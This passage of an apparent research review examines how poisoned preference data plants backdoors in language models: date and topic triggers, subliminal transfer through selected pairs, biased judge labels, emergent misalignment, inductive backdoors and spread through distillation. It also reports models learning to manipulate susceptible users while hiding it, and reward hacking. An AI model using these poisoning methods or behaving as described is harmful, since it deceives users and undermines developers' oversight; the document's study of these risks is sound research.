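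It isn't clear how the models represent the boundary. They may have learned something like "after 2023", or they may match each year to the nearest one from training. Both would give the same results for these eight years. Testing years much further away, or dates described in words, could help show which is right.

Fu and colleagues call the result a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently after release. The models did change their behaviour based on the date, but only after the training data had rewarded them for it. A simpler practical risk is that a behaviour tied to future years could appear long after the developer's tests without anyone typing a trigger, because many chatbots receive the current date along with the user's prompt.

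Models don't always learn such a general trigger. When the trigger was one fixed question, Fu and colleagues tested six rewordings. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness fell by 48 points with the original question but by only 2 to 19 points with the rewordings. For Qwen-1.5-14b, the drop was 50 points with the original and 4 to 29 with the rewordings. These models relied heavily on the exact wording. Because the question never varied in training, they could recognise it without learning its meaning, whereas two poisoned years and two earlier clean ones allowed a model to learn a rule based on the order of the dates.

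A trigger can also be a topic. Wu and colleagues used any text about artificial intelligence as a trigger, then had three language models rewrite the poisoned examples, as a developer might when producing new training data. Rare-word triggers disappeared completely, but the AI topic survived in more than 99% of examples. Users who don't know about the attack will set off such a trigger by asking an ordinary question about AI. The trigger also has no clear boundary, since a question about factory robots may or may not count as a question about AI.

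### Does the trigger bring other changes with it?

An attacker who plants a brand name wants nothing else to change. To check for side effects on triggered prompts, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each model's answers to 100 test prompts with those annotators had originally preferred. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answer more helpful.

| Model | Clean control | Poisoned, range over the four names |
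|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | 71% | 49–56% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 58% | 26–51% |
| Phi-2 | 63% | 63–75% |

Phi-2 shows no fall, but it had hardly learned the injected behaviour, with an average attack success of 3.6%. Its result is therefore weak evidence that poisoning can have no side effects.

Some of the fall in the other two models comes from the injected behaviour itself, because an answer with an irrelevant mention of Starbucks is less helpful. But Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla in only about 6% of triggered answers, and its win rate fell by 15 points. Even if every mention had turned a win into a loss, about 9 points would remain unexplained. With only 100 prompts, a gap of that size could be chance, but the same poisoned model also won just 34% of direct comparisons with the clean control, which is harder to put down to chance. The poison probably made triggered answers worse in ways unrelated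 to Tesla. This comparison doesn't cover ordinary prompts, so it can't show whether quality also fell without the trigger.

### Why a model can rank an answer higher but seldom write it

The models that Wu and colleagues trained with DPO ranked the planted answer higher on nearly all poisoned pairs but mostly didn't write such answers to new prompts, since an answer can beat its rival and still be very improbable. Training through a reward model has a related obstacle, because the reward model can only score answers that the language model actually writes. The sampling method used by Baumgärtner and colleagues makes this easy to calculate. If the language model writes a planted answer with probability $q$, the chance of at least one among 32 samples is

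$$1-(1-q)^{32}.$$

This is about 3% when $q$ is 0.1%, 28% when $q$ is 1%, and over 80% when $q$ is 5.3%. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded if the planted mentions made up more than 5.3% of samples before the first round.

The reward model also has to choose the planted answer when it appears. All but one of the successful attacks needed a reward model that preferred planted answers to the original favourites at least 83% of the time. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank the same samples, it selected few planted answers until they were already the majority. Once the language model writes planted answers and the reward model favours them, each round makes them more common, which gives the next round more to choose from. The language model has to write a harmful answer before the reward model can favour it, which probably also helps explain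 why Rando and Tramèr could corrupt the reward model with a tenth of the poison needed to corrupt the final model.

DPO doesn't need such a lucky sample, because it trains directly on answers already in the data. But standard DPO also has no stage that further rewards the model's own planted answers. The share of triggered answers that show the planted behaviour varies widely. Fu and colleagues got Qwen-1.5-14b to mention Starbucks in almost all triggered answers at a poison ratio of 3%, while Wu and colleagues got only 7% from a different Qwen model at a ratio of 10%. Fu's attack used a fixed question to trigger a name, whereas Wu's planted an attitude towards a whole subject. Models can learn a subject trigger well if the data contain enough poison. When Wu and colleagues trained models to imitate poisoned labels instead of using DPO, with AI as the trigger, the planted behaviour appeared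 on over 99% of new triggered prompts at a poison ratio of 10%, though in some set-ups on under 8% at a ratio of 2%. Those runs used a different task and other models, so they don't isolate the effect of DPO.

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that DPO is much easier to poison than training with a reward model, because it took only 0.5% of the data rather than at least 4%. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a research review, repeats that DPO is "surprisingly susceptible". Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, tried Rando and Tramèr's attack on DPO, KTO and two other methods, and also questions their robustness.

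The 0.5% and 4% figures aren't directly comparable, however, because Pathmanathan and colleagues reached the lower one by using a cleanly trained copy of the model to select the most influential pairs. With randomly chosen pairs, the attack on DPO needed 4% to 5% poison, about the same as the reward-model route. The lower figure also depended on long training. After five passes over the data, selected poison at 0.5% of the data gave an average harmfulness rating of 3.4 out of 5, the same as random poison at 4%. After two passes, the rating was 2.1, barely above the 2.0 for random poison at the same proportion.

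The pairs also had to be chosen for the particular model. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, so an attacker who chose pairs using the wrong model would probably lose much of the advantage.

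## Can preference data on one subject change answers on unrelated subjects?

In the poisoned data described so far, the preferred answers showed the planted behaviour. They named Starbucks, repeated a false headline or complied with a harmful request. Testers looked for the same behaviour in new answers. Preference data might also change how a model behaves on subjects the data don't cover.

Laboratory experiments show that preference data can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In one, researchers took genuine comparisons from a public collection, left out every pair that mentioned elephants, and trained a model that then brought elephants into its advice on household budgets. But they had chosen every training pair for its effect, from comparisons on a wide range of subjects. There is far less evidence on whether a malicious voter or annotator could cause a similar spread by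 adding a few false judgements on one subject to honest data.

### How an ordinary comparison can favour an unrelated behaviour

The elephant experiment comes from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to an earlier finding called subliminal learning. In that experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the original model came to favour owls after being trained on those lists. Aden-Ali and colleagues wanted a general explanation that would also cover ordinary text.

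Their explanation starts from *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's prompt, such as "answer in Spanish". Write $s$ for the system prompt, $x$ for the user's prompt and $y$ for the answer. They assume that

$$\log \pi(y \mid s, x) \approx a(s) \cdot b(x,y).$$

Here $a(s)$ is a list of numbers that depends only on the system prompt, and $b(x,y)$ is a list of the same length that depends only on the prompt and answer. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. This assumption, called *log-linearity*, is strong because it means that a single list describes everything a system prompt does to every possible answer. Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) say in *Lecture 20*, a set of lecture notes on the work, that lists of about 10,000 numbers capture much of the structure in real models.

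The argument from log-linearity to owls has four steps.

1. Adding a system prompt changes an answer's log-probability by $[a(s) - a(\varnothing)] \cdot b(x,y)$, where $\varnothing$ stands for no system prompt. The difference in brackets is a direction, and moving along it makes the model behave more as if it had received the instruction.
2. Preference tuning in these experiments uses no system prompt. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that it leaves $b$ almost unchanged and mainly moves $a(\varnothing)$, the model's default position.
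3. To make the preferred answer $y_w$ likelier relative to the rejected answer $y_l$, DPO pushes the default position towards $b(x,y_w) - b(x,y_l)$.
4. If that push points even slightly in the direction from step 1, the model moves slightly towards behaving as instructed, although nobody has given it the instruction.

So a comparison favours owls if an instruction to love owls would widen the gap between its two answers. A language model called the *teacher* can measure this from four probabilities:

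$$w = \big[\log \pi(y_w \mid s,x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid s,x)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Neither answer about the wine stain on a carpet has anything to do with owls, but the pair can still score above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher normally assigns the preferred answer a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −32, a gap of 2. With the instruction to love owls, it assigns them −33 and −35.4. Both answers have become less likely, but the gap has grown to 2.4, so the pair scores 0.4.

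Most pairs have a small positive or negative score for almost any instruction. In a random sample, these scores tend to cancel out. *Logit-linear selection* adjusts each score for the length of the answers, discards the negative ones and keeps the highest of the rest, so their small effects add up. If each selected pair moves the model 0.02 units towards owls and one unit forwards or backwards, at random, along some other direction, then after 70,000 pairs the model has moved 1,400 units towards owls but typically only about 265 along the other direction. This is because the typical total of random steps grows with the square root of their number.

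The model in training, the *student*, never receives the system prompt. Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its preferences will still shift in a way that correlates with the system prompt's effect. The conditions include log-linearity and a teacher identical to the student before training. The guaranteed correlation is at least

$$\frac{1}{10\,C^{1.5}},$$

where $C$ is at least 1 and has to be larger when the selected scores are more unequal. The guarantee is therefore never better than 0.1. It also rests on a closer fit to log-linearity than they could show. When they measured a table of 2,000 system prompts by 2,000 prompt-answer pairs, they found the expected overall pattern, but not the accuracy at every entry that the proof requires.

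The measured correlations were much higher than the guarantee. When OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, was both teacher and student, they ranged from 0.47 to 0.57 across ten animals. When a model from another family, Qwen3-8B, selected the pairs, they fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. The share of the student's answers that mentioned the target animal also fell, from 29.9% to 3.2%. The theory therefore seems to explain part of why the effect occurs, though it doesn't predict its size.

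Preference data suit this method better than single example answers do. On a conference poster, Aden-Ali and colleagues explain that example answers in a typical dataset all push in a similar direction, towards whatever the dataset was built to teach. Subtracting the rejected answer from the preferred one removes much of what the two share. The remaining differences vary more in direction, so there are more directions to choose from.

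### What the selected pairs taught the models

Aden-Ali and colleagues tried three kinds of target behaviour. All the pairs came from Tulu 2.5, a large public mixture of preference datasets.

| Target behaviour | Content removed before selection | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning one of ten animals | Any pair that names the animal | OLMo2-7B, Qwen3-8B, Rnj-1 | Often close to the rate of an instructed model when teacher and student were the same, modest otherwise |
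| Answering in one of ten foreign languages | Pairs with text in that language | The same three | Often switched language, especially OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B |
| Answering as an evil ruler | None described | Rnj-1, Gemma-7B, OLMo3-7B | Matched or exceeded an instructed model on one question, but only one student changed clearly on another |

In the animal experiment, each student answered ten general questions, on subjects such as remote work and forming habits, 100 times each. The untrained models almost never mentioned the animals. A student trained on pairs selected for elephants compared unexpected bills to "little elephant friends" lurking in the bushes. The experiment had no control trained on random pairs, but this probably matters little because ordinary preference tuning is unlikely to make a model mention the animals when answering such questions.

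The language result is more surprising, because changing language affects every word of an answer. The selected data contained almost no Spanish and the test questions were in English, yet students often answered in Spanish. The effect also crossed between model families, since pairs selected using OLMo2-7B changed Qwen3-8B. But students from other families were unstable, and later in training their answers often broke down into repeated text. Aden-Ali and colleagues suspect that the teacher's direction for "answer in Spanish" only roughly matches the student's, so long training pushes the student past the intended behaviour and its answers become nonsense.

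The evil-ruler experiment had the best control, a student model trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The commercial model GPT-5 mini judged 100 answers to each test question. When asked how to handle challenges to a ruler's authority, students trained on selected pairs gave evil answers about as often as models instructed to be evil, or more often. This was partly because the instructed models sometimes refused to answer.

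This is weaker evidence of a general change in character than it may appear. The test questions began by telling the model that it ruled a kingdom, which invites role-play. The comparison between students used each student's highest rate across 11 points in training. When asked whether to build a hospital or a weapons factory, only OLMo3-7B gave clearly more evil answers than the controls. The data may also have contained some traces of the persona. The filters that Aden-Ali and colleagues list for this experiment concern length and format, and one data source, a collection about helpful and harmless answers, includes some openly harmful ones.

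A second group has since tested the method with broader measures. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to make models either sycophantic or misaligned. They measured sycophancy by how far a model's answers to factual questions changed when the user stated a belief. They measured misalignment by having a language model judge answers to open-ended questions that did not cast the student as a tyrant. They trained five students on each selection, and four of the five students were unrelated to the teacher. Every student showed more of the target trait than it had before training, and more than it did after training on random pairs. This is good evidence that the effect isn't confined to one laboratory or to harmless quirks such as naming animals.

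Hu and colleagues also found some evidence that training on selected pairs acts like a system prompt. If it does, a search through possible system prompts should find one that fits the pairs well and describes the trait. For almost all the students, at least one of three searches found a prompt from which an automated auditor could usually name the trait. Searches on random pairs almost always returned generic prompts. But individual searches could fail badly. One search on the sycophancy pairs with Llama-3.1-8B returned a message from a friend recommending a film.

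### How much does this say about poisoned votes?

These experiments show that a behaviour can appear in a model even when its preference data contains no examples of it. They don't show that preference data on one subject can have this effect, because the selected pairs came from a broad mixture of subjects. The pairs all pushed the teacher in the same direction, but a reader would struggle to see this in them.

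The attacker also has unusual control, because every pair in the training set was selected, making the poison ratio effectively 100%. The attacker only decides which genuine comparisons to leave out, without changing labels or writing text. A supplier of a public dataset could do this and call the result a cleaned-up version. A person who casts a few hundred votes among thousands could not exert the same control, because honest pairs would push the model in other directions. These experiments leave open how quickly honest pairs would cancel the effect.

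Training also differed from normal practice. Aden-Ali and colleagues kept only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer, or 20 for the evil ruler, and Hu and colleagues kept 20, so both groups trained on little more than each answer's opening sentence. Aden-Ali and colleagues found the most striking transfer with shorter answers. They expect similar effects from whole answers, and their theory doesn't depend on shortening them, but the published successes come mainly from shortened answers.

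Also, the students could already produce the target behaviours when instructed. In the lecture notes, Shetty and colleagues describe subliminal effects as drawing out tendencies latent in a model rather than giving it wholly new information. If that is right, selected pairs might easily make a chatbot flattering or hostile but be a poor way to teach it a false unemployment figure. None of these experiments tried to plant a specific false fact.

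### Restraining the update can increase the transfer

A developer worried about side effects might limit how far preference tuning can change the model. One way is to train a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of added parameters that can change the model in only a few directions (the number of directions is the adapter's *rank*). Another is to raise $\beta$, which in DPO more strongly discourages departures from the model's earlier behaviour.

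In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on pairs chosen by logit-linear selection and found that two precautions, low-rank adapters and a larger $\beta$, increased the hidden effect. Wherever the hidden preference transferred at all, low-rank adapters transferred it more strongly than training all the parameters. In tests with 15,000 selected pairs, a larger $\beta$ increased the transfer at every adapter size they tried, while a small enough $\beta$ removed it.

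Feng and colleagues suggest that limiting how a student can change favours simple solutions. A student free to change in many ways can fit each pair separately by learning details specific to it. A restricted student does better with one change that helps a little on all the pairs, which in this case is adopting the hidden preference. This fits the argument from log-linearity, in which the pairs share only a push in one direction. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and it may not apply to poisoned data that shows the behaviour openly.

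The results also show the worst-case transfer for each configuration rather than the typical transfer. Feng and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and reported the one that produced the strongest hidden preference. They excluded students whose answers had become incoherent. A developer would choose a learning rate for other reasons and might see a much smaller effect.

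The evidence on adapter rank is less settled than the evidence on $\beta$. For subliminal learning from number lists, transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256. For selected preference pairs, transfer fell with rank on some datasets, stayed about level on others, and rose in preliminary runs with a small OLMo model. It is safest not to rely on either a low-rank adapter or a strong penalty to keep out an unwanted effect.

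Feng and colleagues also found that some student models showed a preference only when they were not asked about it directly. When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but they mentioned the target animal in answers to everyday questions. A narrow test could therefore miss this effect altogether, whereas in the experiments with malicious votes the narrow test made the effect look larger than it was in free writing.

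### Can a rater pass on a preference through labels alone?

Logit-linear selection keeps the existing labels and chooses which pairs to train on. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a biased judge could pass on a preference by choosing the labels instead. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy of the model, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas, acted as judge. The continuation whose probability the instruction raised most became the preferred answer, and the one it raised least became the rejected answer. The student then trained on up to 30,000 such pairs with DPO.

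A control student was trained on labels from a judge without the instruction. Another student was trained on the biased labels in reverse, which should push it away from the animal. Magistrali and colleagues asked each student 50 multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. The table shows the share of questions on which each student gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did. If the preference transferred, this share should be above 50% for the original labels and below 50% for the reversed ones.

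| Target animal | Labels from judge's probabilities | Same, reversed | Labels from judge's written choice | Same, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% | 82% | 100% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% | 72% | 100% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% | 54% | 66% |

The cat and lion preferences clearly transferred when the labels came from the judge's probabilities. Reversing the labels reversed the effect, so training on numbers alone can't explain it. The panda preference did not transfer.

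The last two columns come from a more realistic judge, which read two continuations and stated which it preferred. With this judge, reversing the labels made students favour the target animal more, not less, so something about the training other than the information in the labels had raised the preference. A judge whose preference came from earlier training, and not only from an instruction, produced the expected pattern for lions and pandas but not for cats. Magistrali and colleagues call these results preliminary and say the judging procedure may need improvement.

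They also describe the version that worked as a channel carrying one bit per comparison. But picking the best and worst of five continuations selects one of 20 ordered pairs, which can carry up to 4.3 bits. The judge that stated a choice between two continuations did provide only one bit, and its preference didn't pass to the student as expected. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a judge can influence the student by choosing which pairs the student trains on, but poor evidence that it can do so through single votes.

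Repeating the process did not reliably strengthen the effect either. In a second round, with new answers and new labels, the difference between original and reversed labels grew for students trained to imitate the preferred continuations, but it shrank for all three animals under DPO. The effects are small and were measured on one model, and Magistrali and colleagues chose the three animals because the judge already showed a measurable preference for them.

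This evidence applies even less directly to human raters. The method worked when the judge and student were copies of the same model and the labels came from the judge's internal probabilities. A person who likes cats has no obvious reason to prefer the number lists to which a language model with a preference for cats would assign higher probability.

### Rewarded habits can bring in unrewarded ones

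Preference training on some behaviours can also change others if the model has learned from other data that they belong together. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and held out the other five. The model also exploited held-out biases.

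The documents described the held-out biases, so the later training did not have to teach the model what they were. Instead, it seems to have taught the model to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. This is far transfer, because behaviour changed in situations the rewards did not cover. But it doesn't mean that rewarding chocolate in recipes would by itself produce the other biases. A voter trying to produce them would have to rely on connections the model had already learned.

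Training on feedback can also produce behaviour that appears only with certain users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. No attacker had set a trigger; the models tied the behaviour to a feature of the conversation that predicted reward. In this setting, honest feedback from most users led the models to hide the manipulation from those users but did not remove it.

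### Direct tests for broad misalignment are rare

In the most worrying form of far transfer, a few bad judgements on one subject would turn a model towards harmful behaviour in general. Some models trained to imitate examples of insecure code go on to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Few studies directly test whether poisoned preferences can have the same effect under DPO, KTO or training with a reward model.

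The experiment by Hu and colleagues comes close to testing this, since it used DPO and measured misalignment on open-ended questions. But they selected the preference pairs for misalignment, so the experiment showed that an attacker can deliberately cause broad misalignment with ordinary-looking data. It didn't test whether an attack with a narrow aim would cause broad misalignment by accident. They note that they studied only datasets built to have hidden effects, though they cite early work reporting similar effects in the wild.

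The experiment with malicious votes on Zephyr-7B could have supplied much of the missing evidence. Its insecure-code run used KTO to reward the same general kind of behaviour that leads to emergent misalignment in supervised training, and the model learned it. The published results don't include that model's answers to open-ended questions outside coding. An easy first test would be to ask it the questions that Hu and colleagues used and compare its answers with those of a clean control. A second control could be trained on the same number of votes for secure code, to separate the effect of the security flaw from the effect of rewarding so much code.

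## Do other kinds of narrow training spread or stay confined?

Researchers have tested *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers, for side effects far more often than preference tuning. Narrow training of this kind sometimes spreads, as in emergent misalignment, where models trained on insecure code also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In other cases the effect stays mostly confined. Models trained on ten poisoned examples among 1,000 ordinary ones used the planted word almost only in one kind of task.

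These studies also differ in how much clean data they used, how long training lasted and what counted as an effect. Comparing them isn't enough to show which difference matters, or what a few hundred malicious votes would do.

### How imitation compares with voting

Write $g(x,y)$ for the direction in which the parameters move to make answer $y$ to prompt $x$ likelier. At the start of training, the push from a single record is

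$$\underbrace{g(x,y)}_{\text{imitation}} \qquad\quad \underbrace{\tfrac{\lambda_D\beta}{4}\,g(x,y)}_{\text{upvote under KTO}} \qquad\quad \underbrace{\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\big]}_{\text{pair under DPO}}$$

Upvoting an answer pushes the model in the same direction as training it to imitate that answer, but with a different weight. If imitating the answer has a side effect, upvoting it could have the same one.

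Training on a preference pair differs from imitating a single answer because much of what the two answers share cancels out. Suppose both answers are Python functions and only the preferred one has a security flaw. Imitating the preferred answer teaches the model both to write Python and to include the flaw, while DPO on the pair mostly teaches it to include the flaw. Whether this makes side effects stronger or weaker is an open question.

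### Emergent misalignment

Betley and others described emergent misalignment in 2025. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists two datasets from that work that caused broad misalignment, one of insecure code and one of "evil numbers".

The effect also occurs with training in fields other than code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned in a single field, on 168 prompts from outside that field, with eight answers per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

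They also measured how much fine-tuning raised the likelihood of a fixed misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. On ten validation pairs, the average shift was almost the same for all three models (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290), although the finance model wrote misaligned answers about seven percentage points more often than the others. As in the experiments with preference data, the shift on fixed answers was a poor predictor of how often a model wrote misaligned answers itself.

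Other researchers have found the effect much less regular than these rates suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with over 200 billion parameters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it also varies across test questions.

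The usual way of measuring emergent misalignment makes the rates hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies still follow the original evaluation, so their rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. The evaluation can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. The team tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across 8 models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways.

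Some of the variation is predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a trained persona appears inside its training domain with how often it appears outside. If $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the two rates, they roughly follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(q_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(q_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2). With the invented values $a=-1$ and $b=1$, a persona that appears in 84% of answers inside its domain would appear in 50% outside it, and one that appears in 50% inside would appear in 16% outside.

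A line fitted to some of the models also predicted the rates of a model left out of the fit, typically accounting for 94% of the variation for a sycophantic persona and 67% for an unsafe one. Using low-rank adapters or weight decay, which also restrains training, made little difference to the relationship.

Two features of these experiments limit what they imply about poisoned votes. In the basic design, the narrow data is the whole training set, while malicious votes would be mixed with honest ones. The length of training also matters. The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned their task before they became misaligned, and stopping early prevented the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. The vote experiments on Zephyr-7B made only one pass over their data. If preference tuning follows the same pattern, such a short run may teach the planted behaviour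 without causing broader misalignment. A developer who makes several passes would have less reason to expect the effect to stay confined.

### Harmless examples can also have broad effects

Insecure code is harmful in itself, so a careful reviewer might remove it from a training set. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Betley and others, describes broad changes from data that a reviewer would probably not object to. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), describes three experiments.

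- A model fine-tuned to give outdated names for birds began to act as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.
- A model fine-tuned on 90 individually harmless facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.
- A model fine-tuned on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film took on the malevolent goals of the first film's Terminator when told that the year was 1984.

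The paper calls the last case an *inductive backdoor*. The model inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from what it already knew about the films. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, models also extended a planted behaviour to years they hadn't seen in training, but the behaviour itself was in the poisoned data.

All three are far transfer, on rung 4 of the ladder of distance (a different behaviour of a related kind) or beyond. They show that narrow data can cause such changes, but not how often it does. Preference data could have a similar effect. If annotators kept preferring an answer with a bird's old name over the same answer with its modern name, the old-fashioned name would be almost the only difference for DPO to learn from. Each judgement might look like a matter of taste, so a check for false labels would help little.

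Ye and colleagues tried to find out how common such datasets are. They counted 90 in five earlier papers, where each dataset had been built by hand or found by accident. They then automated the search, partly by having language models repeatedly revise descriptions of possible datasets and keeping the versions that worked best. They fine-tuned a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on each candidate dataset, which had about 150 prompts and answers, then tested the model for one of eight chosen behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. They found 6,575 datasets with a measurable side effect, and many of these also had the effect on other models.

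Machine-learning researchers found the side effects hard to predict. On a sample of 64 datasets, they predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%.

The search favoured datasets that had such effects, so the number it found is weak evidence of how often ordinary data has them. The threshold was also fairly low. A dataset qualified if the behaviour appeared in at least three answers and its rate exceeded the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the original model's rate. A second judge then rescored the answers in case the first was too lenient, but because the answers were the same, this doesn't rule out chance. The datasets that had the same effect on other models are stronger evidence.

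These results seem to conflict with the finding that emergent misalignment is concentrated in very large models, but both could be right. Narrow datasets may rarely have broad effects on small models, even though a long search can find thousands that do. As with logit-linear selection, a supplier of a public dataset could exploit this far more easily than a voter could.

### When rewards drive the change

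Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic as evidence that reinforcement learning can also cause side effects outside the training domain. The study was about *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

Training with a flawed scoring rule is the closest parallel to poisoned feedback, because a reward model trained on poisoned judgements also gives high scores to answers that don't deserve them. It suggests that broad side effects can arise without examples for the model to copy. But a flawed scoring rule can reward the same trick every time it works, so the model may encounter the flaw throughout training, whereas a few malicious votes would affect only a small part of what a reward model learns.

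Rando and Tramèr's murder-only run is a more direct comparison because it used poisoned preferences. The backdoor spread little to other harmful subjects, but Rando and Tramèr tested only for compliance with harmful requests, so they could have missed a change in the model's character.

### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

The best evidence for confinement comes from *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures a planted behaviour both where the attacker wants it and where the attacker doesn't. The task itself, such as writing a poem from a title, determines whether the model is meant to show the behaviour, so there is no trigger word.

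The benchmark has two separate sets of tasks. The target set has three creative-writing tasks: writing a poem from a title, expanding a summary into a story, and writing a story around given facts. The benign set includes 1,000 ordinary training examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks. For each run, Sun and colleagues added ten poisoned examples of one target task. They tested the model on 500 new prompts from that task and on 500 prompts from 50 benign tasks that were not in the training data.

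The poisoned answers contained a planted year, animal, place or person's name. In some runs it was always the same word, and in others it could be any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. The word appeared once or five times per answer. These options gave 16 combinations, which the team tried on 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

The planted word appeared in an average of 38.8% of answers on the poem task, 22.0% on the summary-expansion task, and 12.3% on the fact-based story task. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% on poems with their most effective combination. On the benign tasks, the spillover rate averaged 0.47%, and the highest rate for any single combination was 6.6%.

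A high success rate on the target task didn't mean a high spillover rate. Qwen-3-8B reached 91.5% on poems in the strongest attack, yet it had the lowest average spillover of all the models, at 0.16%. The abstract's figure of less than 0.5% leakage holds for the overall average, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both averaged over 1.3%.

The models did generalise in one respect, learning to insert a year rather than repeat particular ones. In the runs that planted years, the ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models wrote an average of 39 different years, most of which were not in those examples. Even so, the models inserted years mostly in the target task.

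#### What the spillover rate leaves out

PoisonForge measures spillover by searching for the planted word, or for any listed word in the planted category. This search would miss a model that had become dishonest, started writing in an old-fashioned style or begun adding irrelevant details to summaries. It can even miss close variants, such as "Guatemalan" when the planted word is "Guatemala". Scores on three general benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average, which makes serious damage to the models' abilities unlikely but doesn't rule out other changes in behavior. The low spillover rate is therefore good evidence that the planted word stayed in its task, but much weaker evidence that nothing else changed.

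The benign tasks may also have made confinement easier. They come from many categories, and some probably call for a short answer or a label, which leaves little room to mention an unrelated country or animal. The three target tasks, by contrast, call for long, inventive answers. Poisoning only poems and then counting the planted word in stories would be a harder test of confinement.

Sun and colleagues found no planted words in the original models' answers to benign tasks, and concluded that the poison caused all the spillover. A smaller weakness of this comparison is that fine-tuning on the 1,000 ordinary examples might have produced a few of those words by itself. A control model fine-tuned only on those examples would test this, though any correction would only reduce the spillover attributed to the poison.

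#### Would preference tuning behave the same way?

The training set made the target task easy to single out because every example of it was poisoned and all the other examples were clean. Preference data from real users would be messier, because honest users might ask for poems too. Their votes would compete with the poisoned ones, and the model would have a less reliable sign of when to insert the word.

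One finding from PoisonForge probably applies to preference tuning too. Training three models to predict the prompt as well as the answer reduced the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. DPO and KTO train the model to predict only the answer, as PoisonForge normally does, so preference tuning resembles the more vulnerable setting.

Average success was 43.1% with low-rank adapters and 4.7% when the team trained all the parameters. However, the team trained the adapters at a learning rate ten times as high, so the gap may come from the size of the training steps rather than the adapters themselves. The 4.7% is therefore not proof that training all the parameters is safe.

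The content-injection experiments by Fu and colleagues, which did use preference data, also suggest that the effects stay confined. But as in PoisonForge, Fu and colleagues counted only mentions of the planted content, so they could not have detected other changes in the models' behaviour.

### The same advertisement in one task or in many

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) compared poison in one task with poison spread over several. They planted advertisements for an invented company in a training set of 10,000 examples and trained a model on it for ten passes. They then used the poisoned model as a teacher, training a smaller student model on its answers. Companies use this method, called *distillation*, to make cheaper models.

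| Where the advertisements were | Model | On the poisoned tasks | On other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 examples of one task | Teacher | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| 25 examples of one task | Student | 76.9% | 0.0% |
| 50 examples across several tasks | Teacher | 69.2% | 5.6% |
| 50 examples across several tasks | Student | 73.6% | 33.4% |

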